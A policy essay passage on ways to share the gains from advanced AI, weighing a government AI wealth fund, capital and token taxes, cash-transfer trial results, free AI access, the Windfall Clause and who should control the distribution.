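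OpenAI has reportedly discussed a much smaller plan, which would give the US government a 5% stake in the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The stake would be worth $62.5 billion at November's valuation. If it paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would get about $9 annually.

Supporters often mention Norway, whose fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000 per American. Norway also invested its oil money in thousands of companies worldwide, while Sanders's fund would own mostly AI companies, so if AI shares halved, the payments would too. But AI shares should do best if AI takes over a lot of paid work, which is when people would most need the money.

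A bigger problem is that the government would own companies it also has to regulate. Blocking a dangerous model would lower the value of the fund and possibly everybody's next payment, so the people who vote on AI safety would have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. A fund without voting rights, run separately from the safety regulator, would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

Taxes can share the gains without public ownership, but only if governments can collect them on the profits. Trammell and Patel give an example in which an investor has equal capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year. Fast growth could therefore make a national capital tax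 ineffective much sooner than governments are used to.

A tax on AI use, such as a tax on each token a customer buys, is harder to avoid because the customer stays in the country. But a hospital that uses AI to treat more patients would also have to pay it. A tax on consumption or unusually high profits would be better targeted. Governments could also tax large inheritances, and Trammell and Patel expect this to reduce saving by less than other capital taxes would.

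### What cash-transfer trials found

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the best-known US trial of a guaranteed income. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the larger payments reduced employment by about two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients spent more on food, rent and helping others. They didn't find better jobs, and early improvements in their mental health had faded by the second year.

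Other results are more encouraging. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since the 1980s. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. In rural Kenya, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues found that each dollar of cash aid raised local output by about $2.50, and that the aid barely affected prices.

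These trials provide little evidence about an economy where work is scarce. Their recipients could look for jobs in a normal labour market, and those in Texas and Illinois knew the money would stop. The money also came from outside, so the trials didn't test what happens when a country has to tax itself to pay everybody. Paying each US adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nine times the payout from Sanders's fund.

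The main outcome, hours worked, would also matter less. Economists worry when people work fewer hours because the economy loses what they would have produced, but that loss is small if AI can produce it anyway. It would be more useful to know how people cope with no prospect of a job for ten years, and whether rents rise when everybody gets the same payment.

Anthropic could study some of this with the $200 million it has set aside for economic policy research. For $144 million, it could pay $1,000 a month for three years to 4,000 people in towns that have just lost a large employer. If it chose half of the eligible towns at random and paid everybody who had lost a job in them, researchers could also measure the effect on local rents and businesses. The results would still come from a country with plenty of jobs elsewhere, but they would be more relevant to the problem.

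### Giving people AI

A developer can share AI itself without waiting for profits or legislation. OpenAI's policy paper treats access to AI as essential for taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. Free access can also reach people in poor countries, such as a farmer in Malawi, who would not receive a dividend from an American wealth fund.

Doing this generously would be expensive. Giving everybody on Earth $5 of compute a month would cost about $500 billion a year, ten times OpenAI's annualized revenue. A developer could start with clinics, schools and small businesses in poor countries, and sign multi-year contracts with them so that they can rely on the service. Without contracts, the developer could withdraw the service whenever paying customers needed the chips.

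Free AI is also a poor substitute for income. If a translator loses all her clients to AI, a free subscription to the same AI won't pay her rent. Free access is most useful to people who have their own land, equipment or customers but lack advice. A developer should therefore count free access separately from its financial commitments, particularly since free access also attracts future customers.

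### Who should decide

Many people think companies have no standing to distribute this kind of wealth. Nobody elected their directors, and a company that chooses who receives its money can reward its friends and quiet its critics. Salvaggio (2026) complains in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that OpenAI presents itself as a responsible steward while it faces growing competition and prepares to sell shares. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better than their clause, but they defend it partly because it needs only a company's agreement, whereas major tax reform needs a political majority.

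Governments have a better claim to decide, but mainly on behalf of their own citizens. Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, yet his fund would pay only Americans. If it divided the same $350 billion among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $42. American politicians are unlikely to propose that, so for some time private commitments may be the only realistic source of money for the rest of the world.

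There may also be a deadline for sharing the gains. Some political scientists think democracy spread because industry needed workers, who could organize and strike. If so, people could lose political power along with their jobs. Trammell and Patel reply that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, but that is not reassuring. It would be safer to pass laws on sharing while employers still need workers.

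Letting AI decide would be another way to avoid relying on companies and governments that people distrust. The idea became a public argument in November, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both said humans should stay in charge. Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, but Axios stood by its report.

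Amodei's distinction is helpful here, though harder to apply than it sounds. Detecting fraud and delivering payments are tasks an AI could do. But if people ask it to do the most good with $251 billion, somebody has to decide what counts as good. An AI that maximizes health per dollar would send nearly all the money to poor countries, while one that compensates displaced workers would send much of it to rich ones. People should choose between those aims through a vote or a treaty, and no developer should let its own model choose.

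Legislation has become more likely since Democrats won both houses of Congress in the US midterms. They take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* considers strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Trump talked in June about AI companies "giving back" to the public, so a modest fund or a voluntary transfer of shares has some chance, though a 50% stock tax probably has very little.

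A developer can commit to an amount before Congress acts and let others decide who receives it. For example, it could promise 10% of its future profits to an independent fund, minus any new tax on AI profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest their Windfall Clause might allow such a deduction. If a new tax took 6%, the developer would still owe the fund 4%. Because the tax would mostly benefit people at home, the contract should reserve at least 3% of profits for people abroad, whatever Congress decides.
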